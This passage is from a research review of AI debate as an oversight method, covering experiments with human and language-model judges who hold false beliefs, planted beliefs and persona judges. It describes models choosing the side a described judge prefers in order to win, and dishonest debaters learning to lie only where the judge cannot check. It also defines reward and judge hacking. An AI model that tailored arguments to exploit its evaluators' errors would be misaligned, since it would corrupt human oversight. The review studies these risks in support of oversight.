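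An opponent did even more to protect judges who started out right. An unopposed argument for a falsehood misled about half of them, while debate misled about 15%. An honest opponent therefore removed about 70% of the harm a dishonest speaker could do, while a dishonest opponent removed about 40% of the good an honest speaker could do. Debate needs this asymmetry, but we can't credit all of it to honesty, because judges who started out right may have known more than those who started out wrong.

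The table also gives a rough idea of how often judges change their minds without hearing the other side. Nineteen per cent of mistaken judges switched to the right answer after a consultant had argued for their wrong one, and 10% of correct judges abandoned the right answer after a consultant had defended it. Some may have noticed that the consultant's case was weak, and some may have been close to guessing from the start. No group of judges answered twice without hearing an argument in between, so it's unclear how many of the 45% who corrected their answers after a debate would have done so anyway.

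Debate improved accuracy equally for mainstream and sceptical judges, measured from each group's starting point. Rahman and colleagues report that debate's benefit was largest for judges with mainstream beliefs, at 15.2 percentage points, but this figure is the gap between their final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. Half of that gap exists because consultancy made them less accurate. A consultant arguing for a falsehood talked 61% of mainstream judges out of a right answer, but only 39% of sceptics.

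The sceptics' figure of 4.7 points is also a gap between debate and consultancy. The main text gives it a p-value of 0.2, meaning that a gap at least that large would be fairly common if there were no real difference, but a figure caption gives a p-value below 0.01. With about 220 sessions in each condition, 0.2 is much more plausible. In the final version, Rahman and colleagues add human judgments of claims about climate change. Its abstract puts debate 4 to 10 points ahead of consultancy across the two subjects and keeps the same figures for COVID-19.

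Differences between the judges also complicate every comparison of the two methods. The consultancy sessions came first, and the researchers then invited 51 of the 68 judges back for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher (63.2% against 61.4%), but careful people may also be harder to mislead, which would exaggerate debate's advantage on harmful reversals. This would not explain why debate failed to correct more mistakes than consultancy, since better judges should, if anything, have helped it do so.

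Debate brought the judges' confidence closer to their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared distance between a stated probability and the truth. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. On average, judges started with slightly worse scores than if they had answered 50% every time. After debate they scored better than that, but they remained overconfident, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

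### Judges whose general belief is false

Because people's general views are only weakly linked to their answers to particular questions, Carro and colleagues wrote questions designed to make that link stronger. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, exascale computing and images of black holes. For each, they wrote a true and a false general statement, and ten narrower questions that someone who believed the false statement would tend to answer incorrectly, as the supersonic sceptic does when asked about the accident in 2000.

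Participants first chose between the two general statements, which showed whether their general belief was true or false. They then answered a narrower question and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next they read a debate on that question between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words for each side, and answered again. Each person judged only one debate, which avoids the nine-debate problem. The researchers recruited about 690 people for five versions of the experiment and kept 507 responses after removing people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly.

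Sorting people by their general belief separated those who mostly had the narrower question wrong from those who mostly had it right. Among people who judged a debate in the basic version, only nine of the 45 with a false general belief (20.0%) had the narrower question right beforehand, compared with 29 of the 47 with a true one (61.7%). After the debate, accuracy rose to 44.4% in the first group, and from 41.3% to 57.6% across both groups.

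The rise from 20.0% to 44.4% is the net result of changes in both directions. Of the 36 people with a false general belief who started with the wrong answer, 13 ended with the right one. This is the 36% correction rate given earlier for unskilled arguments for the truth. Two of the nine who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. With so few people, the true correction rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 22% to 52%.

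Carro and colleagues do not count the improvement in this group as statistically significant. On its own, a split of 13 changes for the better and two for the worse would be very unlikely by chance (p is about 0.007). But they ran many comparisons, which made it more likely that at least one would look impressive by luck. After they adjusted for this, the p-value was 0.163. Only the improvement across all 92 judges remained significant after the adjustment (p = 0.028).

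Two other versions of the experiment also provide single-judge results, because participants read a debate and gave their own verdicts before discussing the question with others. The counts can again be calculated from the published percentages. Everyone in this table had a false general belief.

| Version of the experiment | Wrong judges corrected | Right judges misled |
|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 36% (13 of 36) | 22% (2 of 9) |
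| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 31% (11 of 35) | 13% (2 of 15) |
| Debate, before a discussion that included AI models | 31% (10 of 32) | 44% (7 of 16) |
| Together | 33% (34 of 103) | 28% (11 of 40) |

The correction rate is similar in all three versions, so one-third is a safer estimate than 36%, with a reasonable range of about 25% to 43%. The increase in overall accuracy varies more. For judges with true and false general beliefs together, it was 16 points in the first version (the published headline figure), 11 in the second and 4 in the third. Pooling all 324 judges gives a rise from 48% to 59%, which is smaller than the published figure but much less likely to be due to chance.

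### How firmly these judges believed it

The judges were not sure of themselves before the debate, which makes a correction rate of one-third less impressive. In the basic version, average confidence beforehand in the group with a false general belief was 61 out of 100. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar subjects partly to keep prior beliefs weak, because they wanted to know whether people could reach correct judgments in that easier case.

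It's unclear what probability 61 represents. If it means that the judge gives the chosen answer a 61% chance, evidence about 1.6 times as likely under the true answer as under the chosen one would be enough to change the verdict. But the scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so a judge who was purely guessing might report zero. In that case, 61 corresponds to about 80%, and the evidence would need to be about four times as likely under the true answer. On either reading, a sound case about whether an airliner existed should easily be strong enough. Yet two-thirds of these judges kept the wrong answer, and as a group they were still less accurate than chance after the debate.

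The false general belief may have distorted how judges read the debate, but the correction rates don't clearly show this. If it had, mistaken judges with the false belief should have been harder to correct than mistaken judges with a true one, whose error was limited to the particular question. In the basic version, debate corrected 36% of the first group and 33% (6 of 18) of the second. Across the three versions, the figures are 33% and 38%, a difference that could easily be chance.

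The effect of a false general belief is clearer among judges who had answered the narrower question correctly. Across the three versions, debate misled 28% of those with a false general belief and 12% of those with a true one. The dishonest debater was defending an account that the first group already accepted, and their correct answer did not fit it. This comparison was unplanned and the numbers are small, but it suggests that a false general belief may cause harm by leaving correct answers unsupported as well as by protecting incorrect ones.

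Another possible explanation for the low correction rate is that the two sides looked equally good to someone who knew little. In the supersonic debate that Carro and colleagues reproduce, the honest side says that the Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and that an American ban in 1973 constrained a functioning market. The dishonest side replies, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A reader who has heard of the Concorde knows at once who is lying, but one who hasn't sees two confident speakers disagree about whether such an aircraft flew and can't check either claim.

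That exchange also followed a rule that probably helped the honest side. Carro and colleagues told each debater to keep to the general statement behind its answer, so the dishonest one had to deny that reliable supersonic airliners existed at all. Without the rule, it could have conceded that the Concorde was one and pointed out that, by its opponent's own dates, the ban came three years before the service began. The researchers had a good reason for the rule, since two models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift into agreement. But a debater trained to win would choose the narrower lie because it is easier to defend.

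The statements are another source of doubt. Although Carro and colleagues wrote them from reliable sources, no subject experts checked them. One general statement counted as true is that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs." Someone who rejects it may be misinformed or may have a stricter idea of what an organ is. A few cases of the second kind would make the group with false general beliefs look more stubborn than it was.

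### Debate and consultancy in the two experiments

Carro and colleagues also ran a consultancy condition with 80 judges. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. The rates for all judges are consistent with the results from Rahman and colleagues.

| | Wrong judges corrected | Right judges misled |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% (74 of 165) | 15% (43 of 283) |
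| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% (79 of 173) | 31% (85 of 275) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% (19 of 54) | 11% (4 of 38) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% (16 of 39) | 44% (18 of 41) |

In both experiments, debate misled a much smaller share of correct judges than consultancy did, but it didn't correct a larger share of mistaken ones. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate "corrected far more beliefs than it reversed". This is accurate, but it compares debate's corrections with its own reversals, so it doesn't mean that debate was unusually good at correcting.

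This doesn't make consultancy a reasonable alternative. In both experiments, judges in consultancy changed slightly more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right (85 against 79 for Rahman and colleagues, and 18 against 16 for Carro and colleagues). Judges who mostly follow an adviser who is right half the time would produce roughly this result. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, consultancy also raised average confidence from 57 to 73, but accuracy did not improve. Debate raised confidence from 58 to 68, and accuracy improved as well.

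Besides the number of speakers, the two conditions differed in format, because the consultancy judges asked questions during the session while the debate judges read a finished transcript. Asking questions could have helped the consultancy judges find the flaws in a false case, or the conversation could have made them more trusting. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, judges could ask questions under both methods and the pattern was the same, so the difference in format is unlikely to explain it.

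The pattern's implications for supervising AI depend on how often judges start out right. If most do, debate helps a great deal by protecting their correct answers. When most start out wrong, the outcome depends on how often debate corrects them. At a correction rate of one-third, 100 judges who all begin with the wrong answer will return about 67 wrong verdicts, and a debater who knows their initial answer will win more often by arguing for it.

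Carro and colleagues tested whether a developer could improve accuracy by keeping only the confident verdicts from a pool of debate judgments. Overall accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 74.0% among judges who rated their confidence after the debate at 75 or more, and 75.0% among those at 85 or more. The stricter threshold discarded nearly three-quarters of the judgments but was only one percentage point more accurate than the looser one. A quarter of the verdicts it kept were still wrong, so some mistaken judges had become as confident as those who were right.

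In the same kind of pool, judges who were less confident before the debate gained about four to five points more accuracy than more confident ones, whichever confidence cutoff the researchers used. The direction matches the results from Rahman and colleagues, but none of these differences was statistically significant. They are also differences in accuracy, so they don't show how the correction rate varied with confidence.

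### Whether a correction carries over to a related question

People can accept a correction on one point and still hold the false belief behind their mistake. The sceptic about supersonic flight, for example, might accept that the United States banned such flights but still believe that the accident in 2000 happened on a test flight. To test for this, another 89 participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same subject.

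They got 58.4% of the second questions right, almost the same as the 57.6% among people who answered the question they had seen debated. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the support is weak. The difference between the two groups could plausibly have been anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so a large loss in transfer would have been easy to miss. The 58.4% was also not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

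Comparing only people who held a false general belief is more informative. Across all five versions of the experiment, these people answered about 30% of the narrower questions correctly before reading anything. Of the 48 who read a debate on a related question, 23 (48%) answered the new one correctly. If the debate had corrected only the point it was about, that figure should have stayed near 30%. The gap is bigger than chance would usually produce, but the comparison was made after the fact, and 48% is still no better than a coin toss.

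The honest debaters' instructions may account for some of this. These debaters had to argue in line with the true general statement, so in a debate about the ban they also repeatedly told the judge that supersonic airliners had existed. Without these instructions, debaters might follow the narrowest line of disagreement, as Irving and colleagues intended, and never address the general belief. The judge can still reach the right verdict in a short debate of this kind, but would bring the same false belief to the next one.

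### Judges who expect the AI to be right

In the experiments so far, the judge's prior belief was about the subject of the debate, but a judge may also have a belief about the AI. People who supervise a capable system will usually assume it is right most of the time, so if they know which answer it prefers, they have a reason to favour that answer before hearing any arguments. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether hearing both sides helps in that situation.

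They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always correct, and its own answer was right on exactly three of the four questions. Everyone gave a first answer with a probability, talked freely with the AI, and answered again. Half first read an AI-written argument for each of the two answers, which amounts to a debate with one turn per side.

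Reading both arguments made people more cautious about the AI's answer. The odds they gave to that answer rose on average by a factor of about three, compared with about five in the group that saw no arguments. When the AI was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who had not.

Reading both arguments produced no clear overall gain. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, and the improvement from first answer to last did not differ reliably between the groups. Recchia and colleagues also found no sign that the arguments held people back more when the AI was wrong than when it was right. If reading both sides mostly makes people doubt the AI, it will help on the questions the AI gets wrong and lower accuracy on the rest. The finding about wrong answers also came from an analysis the researchers had not specified in advance. People who read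 both arguments ended up slightly less well calibrated.

Accepting the AI's answer every time would have scored 75%, better than participants did on average after talking to it. This comparison is awkward for any method of oversight, and other debate experiments with human judges seldom report it. A judge can beat consultancy by a wide margin and still do worse than someone who copies the answer the AI would have given if asked directly. Such copying is useless as supervision because it would miss every mistake the AI made.

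In 72 cases, a participant still reached the right answer although the AI's own answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read those conversations and found that in 20 of them the AI had happened to argue for the right answer this time. In 40 others, the participant had drawn contradictions out of the AI or pieced together the answer from several questions. An opposing debater is supposed to do this for the judge, and the finding suggests that exposing an inconsistency can help even people inclined to trust the speaker.

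In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people check an AI's long answers by researching online. Participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, whether or not they had received structured guidance on how to investigate. So access to outside sources is not enough to protect a judge who starts out expecting to agree.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied confirmation bias directly in *Argumentative Experience*, using debates among several AI-generated characters on controversial issues. According to Carro and colleagues, these debates did not shift people's beliefs more than an ordinary presentation of search results did, but they did offer some protection to people with a strong tendency towards bias. Because the issues were controversial, a shift in belief was not necessarily a correction, so the result is better evidence about whether debate changes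 opinions than about whether it leads people to the truth.

### Untrained debaters and lightly held beliefs

None of the experiments on prior beliefs used debaters trained to win debates. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues gave ordinary AI models instructions and a side to defend. Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by optimising their outputs at the time of use, not by training them on judges' verdicts. These experiments therefore don't show how either side would argue after training on thousands of debates before people who share the same false belief.

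Training could raise or lower the correction rate. An honest debater might learn to find the one fact a sceptic can't dismiss, as the AI in the conspiracy experiments did when it knew the believer's reasons. A dishonest debater might learn to concede what the judge can check and lie only about the rest. The models in these experiments were probably worse at arguing dishonestly because their developers had trained them to be truthful. If so, mistaken judges may be corrected less than one-third of the time when the dishonest debater is a better liar.

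The judges' beliefs, like the debaters, made for an easy test. Few people's friendships or identity depend on whether exascale computers exist. Rahman and colleagues recruited people with strong opinions about the pandemic, but asked them about claims that had little to do with those opinions. The conspiracy believers who considered their theory most important came closest in this work to having a deeply held belief, and they moved by only about six points when an AI argued for the truth unopposed.

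Carro and colleagues point out that one reason for the gap is that the subjects on which people have the strongest convictions, such as divisive political questions, often have no agreed answer, so nobody can say whether a judge has been corrected. But some conspiracy theories are firmly held and plainly false. An experimenter could recruit people who believe one, measure how much it matters to them, and have them judge a debate on a claim that follows from it. A second group would answer the same questions twice with no debate in between, to show how many of the corrections the debate had caused.

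## Language-model judges given false beliefs

People who hold a particular false belief are slow and expensive to recruit. Language models are more convenient judges because an experimenter can write the belief into their instructions and run hundreds of debates. Carro and colleagues did this with eight models. Most judges given a false belief still answered incorrectly, and two of the five commercial models became less accurate after the debate. But a model that sticks to a false belief because it is in the instructions may not resemble a person who can't give up a false belief.

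### How researchers plant a belief

With no belief planted, the five commercial models chose the true statement between 85% and 93% of the time before reading any debate, so there were few mistakes for debate to correct.

The simplest way to give a model a belief is to state it in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. Carro and colleagues told each judge that it believed either the true or the false general statement about the topic, and that it should "respond authentically from this perspective". In some versions they also gave the judge a persona with a stated religion, race, gender and political affiliation.

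They also tried changing three small open models from the inside, by limiting their activations, the numbers a model computes while turning a prompt into an answer. Each model answered 50 science questions in character, for example as a sceptic with a lifelong fear of flying, and its activations differed on average from those of the ordinary assistant. That difference gives a direction, v, that stands for the character. While the model judges a debate, the procedure measures how far its activations, h, point in that direction, and raises the reading to a threshold τ if it is too low:

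h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the reading. With a threshold of 5, a reading of 2 becomes 5 and a reading of 7 stays at 7.

This procedure was a poor way to plant a belief when used alone. Two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, still chose the true statement about two-thirds of the time when playing characters who should have been misinformed. The third, Gemma-3-4B, became less accurate even when playing scientists (61.5%, against 72.3% with no character), so the procedure seems to have damaged its knowledge. The system prompt worked better. In the commercial models, 87% of first answers matched the planted belief. Among people, 67% of first answers matched the general belief they had chosen themselves.

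### Belief or role-play

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't agree on what would count as a belief in a language model, and their instructions to the judge make the question harder to settle. Before the verdict, they tell the judge to take its stated belief into account, rely only on that belief and the debate, and ignore its general knowledge. They also tell it that it may change its mind if the debate provides strong enough reasons. The judge is therefore following an instruction whether it keeps the false belief or drops it. Carro and colleagues say this conflict may explain part of their mixed results.

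A language model instructed to hold a false belief is like someone asked to play a flat-earther on a jury, since the same model usually gives the right answer once the instruction is gone. The juror might vote for a flat earth however good the opposing case was, and the vote would show very little about how real flat-earthers respond to evidence. A useful check would be to remove the planted belief after the verdict and ask the model the question again. If it then answered correctly, it had probably been playing a part.

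### Results for the commercial models

The table shows each model's accuracy before and after the debate. The last two columns cover judges given a false belief, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Accuracy, no planted belief | Accuracy, planted false belief | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% to 78.9% | 13.1% to 8.1% | 8% (13 of 172) | 88% (23 of 26) |
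| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% to 90.4% | 16.7% to 5.6% | 4% (6 of 165) | 85% (28 of 33) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% to 84.8% | 17.7% to 26.8% | 26% (42 of 163) | 69% (24 of 35) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% to 96.0% | 6.1% to 7.6% | 6% (12 of 186) | 75% (9 of 12) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% to 91.3% | 3.5% to 20.2% | 21% (40 of 191) | 100% (7 of 7) |

Among judges given a false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose, both by too much to put down to chance. GPT-4o's rise is less certain (p = 0.036 before adjusting for multiple comparisons), and the changes for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most but still gave the wrong verdict four times out of five.

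Most surprisingly, most of the few judges who started with the right answer despite the planted belief gave it up after the debate (last column). The combined results for all five models, including judges with a planted true belief, show a pattern that people don't share. The figures for people come from the three versions of the human experiment in which participants judged a debate alone.

| General belief | First answer | People who switched | Models that switched |
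|---|---|---|---|
| False | Wrong, so it fits the belief | 33% | 13% (113 of 877) |
| False | Right, so it conflicts | 28% | 81% (91 of 113) |
| True | Right, so it fits the belief | 12% | 1% (12 of 918) |
| True | Wrong, so it conflicts | 38% | 83% (60 of 72) |

When a model's first answer conflicted with its planted belief, it switched about four times out of five, whether that answer was right or wrong. People in the same position switched about a third of the time. (The model counts overstate the amount of evidence, because all five models judged the same debates, and each judged them twice with the arguments in a different order.)

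This may be because each debater had to keep to one general statement, which made it clear from the transcript which answer went with which belief. For example, one question is about the research of Jacob Hanna, who makes synthetic embryo models from stem cells. A model told that such embryos are impossible may at first answer correctly from memory. After the debate, it is obvious that this answer conflicts with the belief the model was given, so the model changes it. If so, the debate made the judges better at following their instructions.

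Carro and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then answer a different question on the same topic. Accuracy among judges with the false belief fell from 14.7% to 5.6%, a larger drop than on the debated question. Reading the debate seems to have made the model's answers more consistent with its assigned view in general.

The arguments still had some effect. Judges gave up a false claim that matched their belief in 13% of cases, but a true one that matched it in only 1%. The honest side therefore had an advantage, though part of it may have come from the models using their own knowledge, which they had been told to ignore.

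### The models' own mistakes

The judges with no planted belief offer a cleaner test because their errors were their own. Debate corrected 42 of the five models' 115 initially wrong answers (37%) and made 41 of their 865 initially right answers wrong (5%). The 37% correction rate is nearly three times the rate for planted falsehoods and close to the one-third found among people.

The match is weak evidence. Some of the 115 answers may have been near-guesses, since the published figures don't give the models' confidence on these questions separately. Others may not have been mistakes, because no expert checked the statements, and an unchecked answer key is sometimes wrong when a strong model disagrees with it. Among models without a planted belief, debate clearly improved overall accuracy only for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.044). These models made so few errors before debate that correcting even a good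 share of them could add only a few points.

### Small open models

Debate did worse with the three small models. With no planted belief, Llama's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen's from 68.2% to 58.6% and Gemma's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Only Gemma's fall is clearly larger than chance would explain.

Llama and Gemma judges with a false belief in the system prompt seemed to improve, with accuracy rising from 25.2% to 32.5% for Llama and from 11.3% to 17.5% for Gemma. But both models tended to favour whichever argument came first. Without any planted belief, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. A judge that always picked the first argument would score 50% over both orders, so it would appear to correct many false beliefs while ignoring what the arguments said. The Llama and Gemma judges with false beliefs gained accuracy only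 when the true argument came first, so their improvement is weak evidence that their beliefs were corrected. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear effect of order.

Qwen came closest to looking entrenched. When a belief, a persona and limited activations all pushed it towards the falsehood, its accuracy fell from 30.7% to 4.1%. It corrected none of its wrong answers, and its average confidence rose from 93 to 98. The commercial models became slightly less confident after debates in which they had a planted belief, even when more of their answers ended up matching that belief.

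### Consultancy with a planted belief

Carro and colleagues tested consultancy with one model judge, Claude Sonnet 4. When the judge held a false belief, its accuracy rose from 11% to 21% with consultancy, whereas debate had lowered it. Consultancy corrected 20% of the wrong answers (36 of 178), compared with 8% for debate.

Consultancy also did much more damage. Judges with a true belief fell from 92% to 75% in consultancy but improved slightly in debate. Carro and colleagues think the judges in consultancy deferred to the only adviser they heard, whatever they had believed at the start. Human judges showed a milder version of the same trade-off, as debate protected right answers but didn't correct more wrong ones.

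The comparison with consultancy isn't entirely fair to debate. The debate judges saw their earlier answer again just before the verdict, while the published consultancy prompt only refers judges back to the belief in their instructions. The reminder may have made debate judges slower to give up a wrong answer.

### Persona judges in the COVID-19 debates

Rahman and colleagues got a much more encouraging result with a similar method. They gave GPT-4o each human judge's age, politics, education and other details, along with that judge's yes-or-no answers to questions about COVID-19. These persona judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debates in which the debaters knew the persona, and 77.3% when the debaters didn't. Human judges reached 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona reached 69.8%.

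Carro and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge, and its final accuracy averaged 60.9% across planted true and false beliefs, so the choice of judge can't explain the gap. Some of the gap probably comes from how closely the beliefs were tied to the questions. On the questions Carro and colleagues wrote, a planted false belief led GPT-4o to the wrong first answer 82% of the time. Rahman and colleagues matched their claims to the survey questions by subject, but a sceptical survey answer didn't necessarily point to the wrong verdict on the claim. For example, a persona who doubts that masks work has no particular reason to deny that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. The human sceptics also began almost as accurate as everyone else.

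The instructions also differed. Rahman and colleagues' persona prompt for consultancy lists the person's beliefs, then instructs the judge to keep an objective tone and work out the truth. A model can set a belief aside much more easily under those instructions than when it has to take the belief into account and ignore what it knows. Carro and colleagues likewise suggest that the two studies may differ in how far the planted beliefs overrode the model's knowledge.

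There is also little sign that the personas reproduced the people they described. After debates, persona judges agreed with the human judges 66.1% of the time, slightly less than GPT-4o did without a persona (67.9%). If a person is right 70% of the time and a model 78%, they will agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes are unrelated. So the persona judges, though more accurate than the people, made largely different mistakes. Their final accuracy of 78.5% is a reason to consider such models as judges, but it doesn't show how many of them started out wrong or how many of those the debate corrected.

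### Judges who lack ability instead

Other experiments tested whether debate helps a weaker model supervise a stronger one, without planting beliefs in the judge. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested this on mathematics, programming, logic, questions about images, and texts hidden from the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, debate gave no consistent advantage over a judge answering alone unless the debaters had information the judge lacked. It could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues suggested that models trained to answer questions directly may not be used to judging debates.

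*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates when debate succeeds and when it fails. In its version of debate, a stronger model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees. A weaker judge, who can see the whole problem, then rules the solution right or wrong. The paper compares this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The score averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones.

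Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less often once a critic had spoken. One of those judges did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed after consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% after debate, when it mostly summarised the critic's opinion. Both problems occurred in both pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs.

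At the start, two of these judges tended to accept wrong solutions and a third tended to reject right ones. Debate helped all three. But these were leanings about whether to trust a solution, and the critic could answer them with evidence that, like the factors of 91, was easy for the judge to check, such as an input on which the program fails.

A judge with a planted belief can't look anything up, and its instructions forbid it to use its general knowledge, so when one debater says that the Concorde carried passengers, it has only that debater's word. It may therefore be unable to do most of the checking that Elasky and colleagues found in successful debates. They caution that their explanation doesn't apply neatly to debates with assigned sides, but it suggests another reason planted beliefs were so hard to change.

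### What carries over to people

Results from models with planted beliefs can't be used to estimate how often debate would correct people. A false general belief made little difference to how often debate corrected people's wrong answers, but in the models it cut the rate from 83% to 13%. Testing only models would have suggested that a false general belief almost rules out correction, which was wrong for people, even for the lightly held beliefs in that experiment. The models also have no reputation or friendships that depend on the belief, so testing them can't show what happens when a person has something to lose by changing their mind.

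The results apply more directly to AI judges. If a developer's instructions to a model judge contain a factual mistake, these experiments suggest that an honest debater will usually fail to overturn it. This holds whether the model believes the mistake or is only following instructions, because the verdict is the same either way.

Models could still help researchers study entrenched beliefs if the studies used errors that the models make unprompted. Researchers could ask a model each question many times in different words, keep the questions it confidently gets wrong every time, and have experts check the answers. The correction rate on those questions would at least measure how often debate corrects mistakes the judge wasn't told to make.

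## What debaters do when they know or learn the judge's views

A judge's false belief does more harm if the debaters can recognise it and pick their side to suit it. The experiments on false beliefs could not show whether debaters would do this, because the researchers assigned the sides. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues recorded the judges' beliefs but did not share them with the debaters. Rahman and colleagues described the persona judges to some debaters, but those debaters could not switch to the side the judge preferred.

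### Choosing a side to suit the judge

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let AI models choose which side to argue after reading a description of the judge. They used o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without training them to debate. Most of the questions were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. A few asked for opinions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

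To find out what each model thought, the researchers first asked it each question five times, told it to take a clear position, and recorded its most common answer. They then reworded the questions and dropped any that a model answered inconsistently, which left 145 of the original 300. They treat the remaining answers as the models' beliefs, though they admit this is a fairly weak measure of belief.

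For each question, the researchers then invented a judge who would probably disagree with the model. In one case, a model had put doing one's duty ahead of retribution, so they made the judge a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. They told the model that its goal was to convince the judge and win, and asked which position it wanted to defend in front of this judge. They asked the same question without describing the judge.

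The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own when they had the description, but rarely departed from their own view without it. The paper plots the rates without stating them, but reports that the description made models much more likely to change sides (p < 0.0001 in both debate and consultancy). So these models could work out which side the judge would like, and they switched to it without having been rewarded for doing so in training.

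Facing an opponent did not reliably discourage models from changing sides. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed sides more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, but the two OpenAI models did so more often in debate.

Because the questions had no agreed right answer, the experiment can't show that a model would defend a falsehood to please a judge. A model that argues for vigilante justice in front of a vindictive judge doesn't deny any fact, and it might be much less willing to say that Concorde never flew. The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues did let debaters choose a side on factual questions, but according to Carro and colleagues, the prompt contained only the question and did not say what the choice was for.

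The 2025 experiment also couldn't produce a confirming equilibrium. Once one model had chosen a side, the researchers assigned its opponent the other, so the two could never both endorse the judge's view.

### Which arguments won

Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the researchers told to be objective, decided these debates instead of the judge in the description. All four debating models were more persuasive when defending their own view than when arguing against it. Carro and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which estimate a player's strength from wins and losses. They take the result as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

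But the judge's own opinions may have decided many of the debates. In one format, the judge ruled on each question 24 times, with different models arguing, and on average it chose the same position 84.5% of the time. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. If the judge shared most of the debaters' moral views, which seems likely on questions such as whether to take a bribe, a model defending its own view was usually defending the judge's view too, and would have won more often even if it argued no better.

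The ratings of argument quality fit this explanation. The researchers asked GPT-5 to compare pairs of arguments by the same model, one for the model's own view and one against it. GPT-5 more often rated the argument against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Yet arguments for the model's own view won more debates, as one would expect if the verdict depended more on the position than on the argument. Carro and colleagues suggest instead that the ratings differ because lying takes effort and so produces more elaborate text, though they say it is unclear whether this applies to AI. Either way, a supervisor couldn't catch a debater arguing against its own view by looking for sloppy arguments.

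The debaters may have won less often because they chose the described judge's side, since the real judge probably disagreed with that side. The paper does not settle how the choice of side affected the results. In training, the real judge would determine the reward, so debaters would have reason to learn that judge's views and ignore a misleading description.

### What training teaches debaters about a judge

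*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first evidence that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. The researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B, on debates about stories that the judge could not read. Each debater had an assigned side, and its reward was the final confidence that a version of GPT-4 Turbo placed in that side. Training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, but training a consultant in the same way produced no gain.

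The researchers then tested the models on a second judge, GPT-4o, which had not been used in training. Versions of the debater that did well with the first judge also did well with the second (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, so the consultants seem to have learned habits that worked mainly on the first judge. Over training, the debaters came to quote nearly twice as much from the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more.

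This is encouraging because it suggests that debaters gain less from learning one judge's quirks when they face an opponent. But the test with a second judge would not detect a false belief that both judges held, since a debater who exploited it would persuade them equally well. The judge in this experiment also had no opinion about the stories, and Arnesen and colleagues had retrained it beforehand to be less inclined to agree with whoever was speaking.

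They also found little sign that rebuttals helped. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading two consultants' arguments side by side, each written without seeing the other. A judge with no prior opinion can pick the side with better quotations, but one who starts out sure of the wrong answer probably needs to hear what is wrong with the case for it.

### Training against a weaker judge

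In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a much stronger model and let it choose its own answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge's verdicts provide the reward. Reward hacking means earning that reward by exploiting flaws in how it is given. Judge hacking is the form of reward hacking in which a model wins by exploiting a judge's errors instead of by being right.

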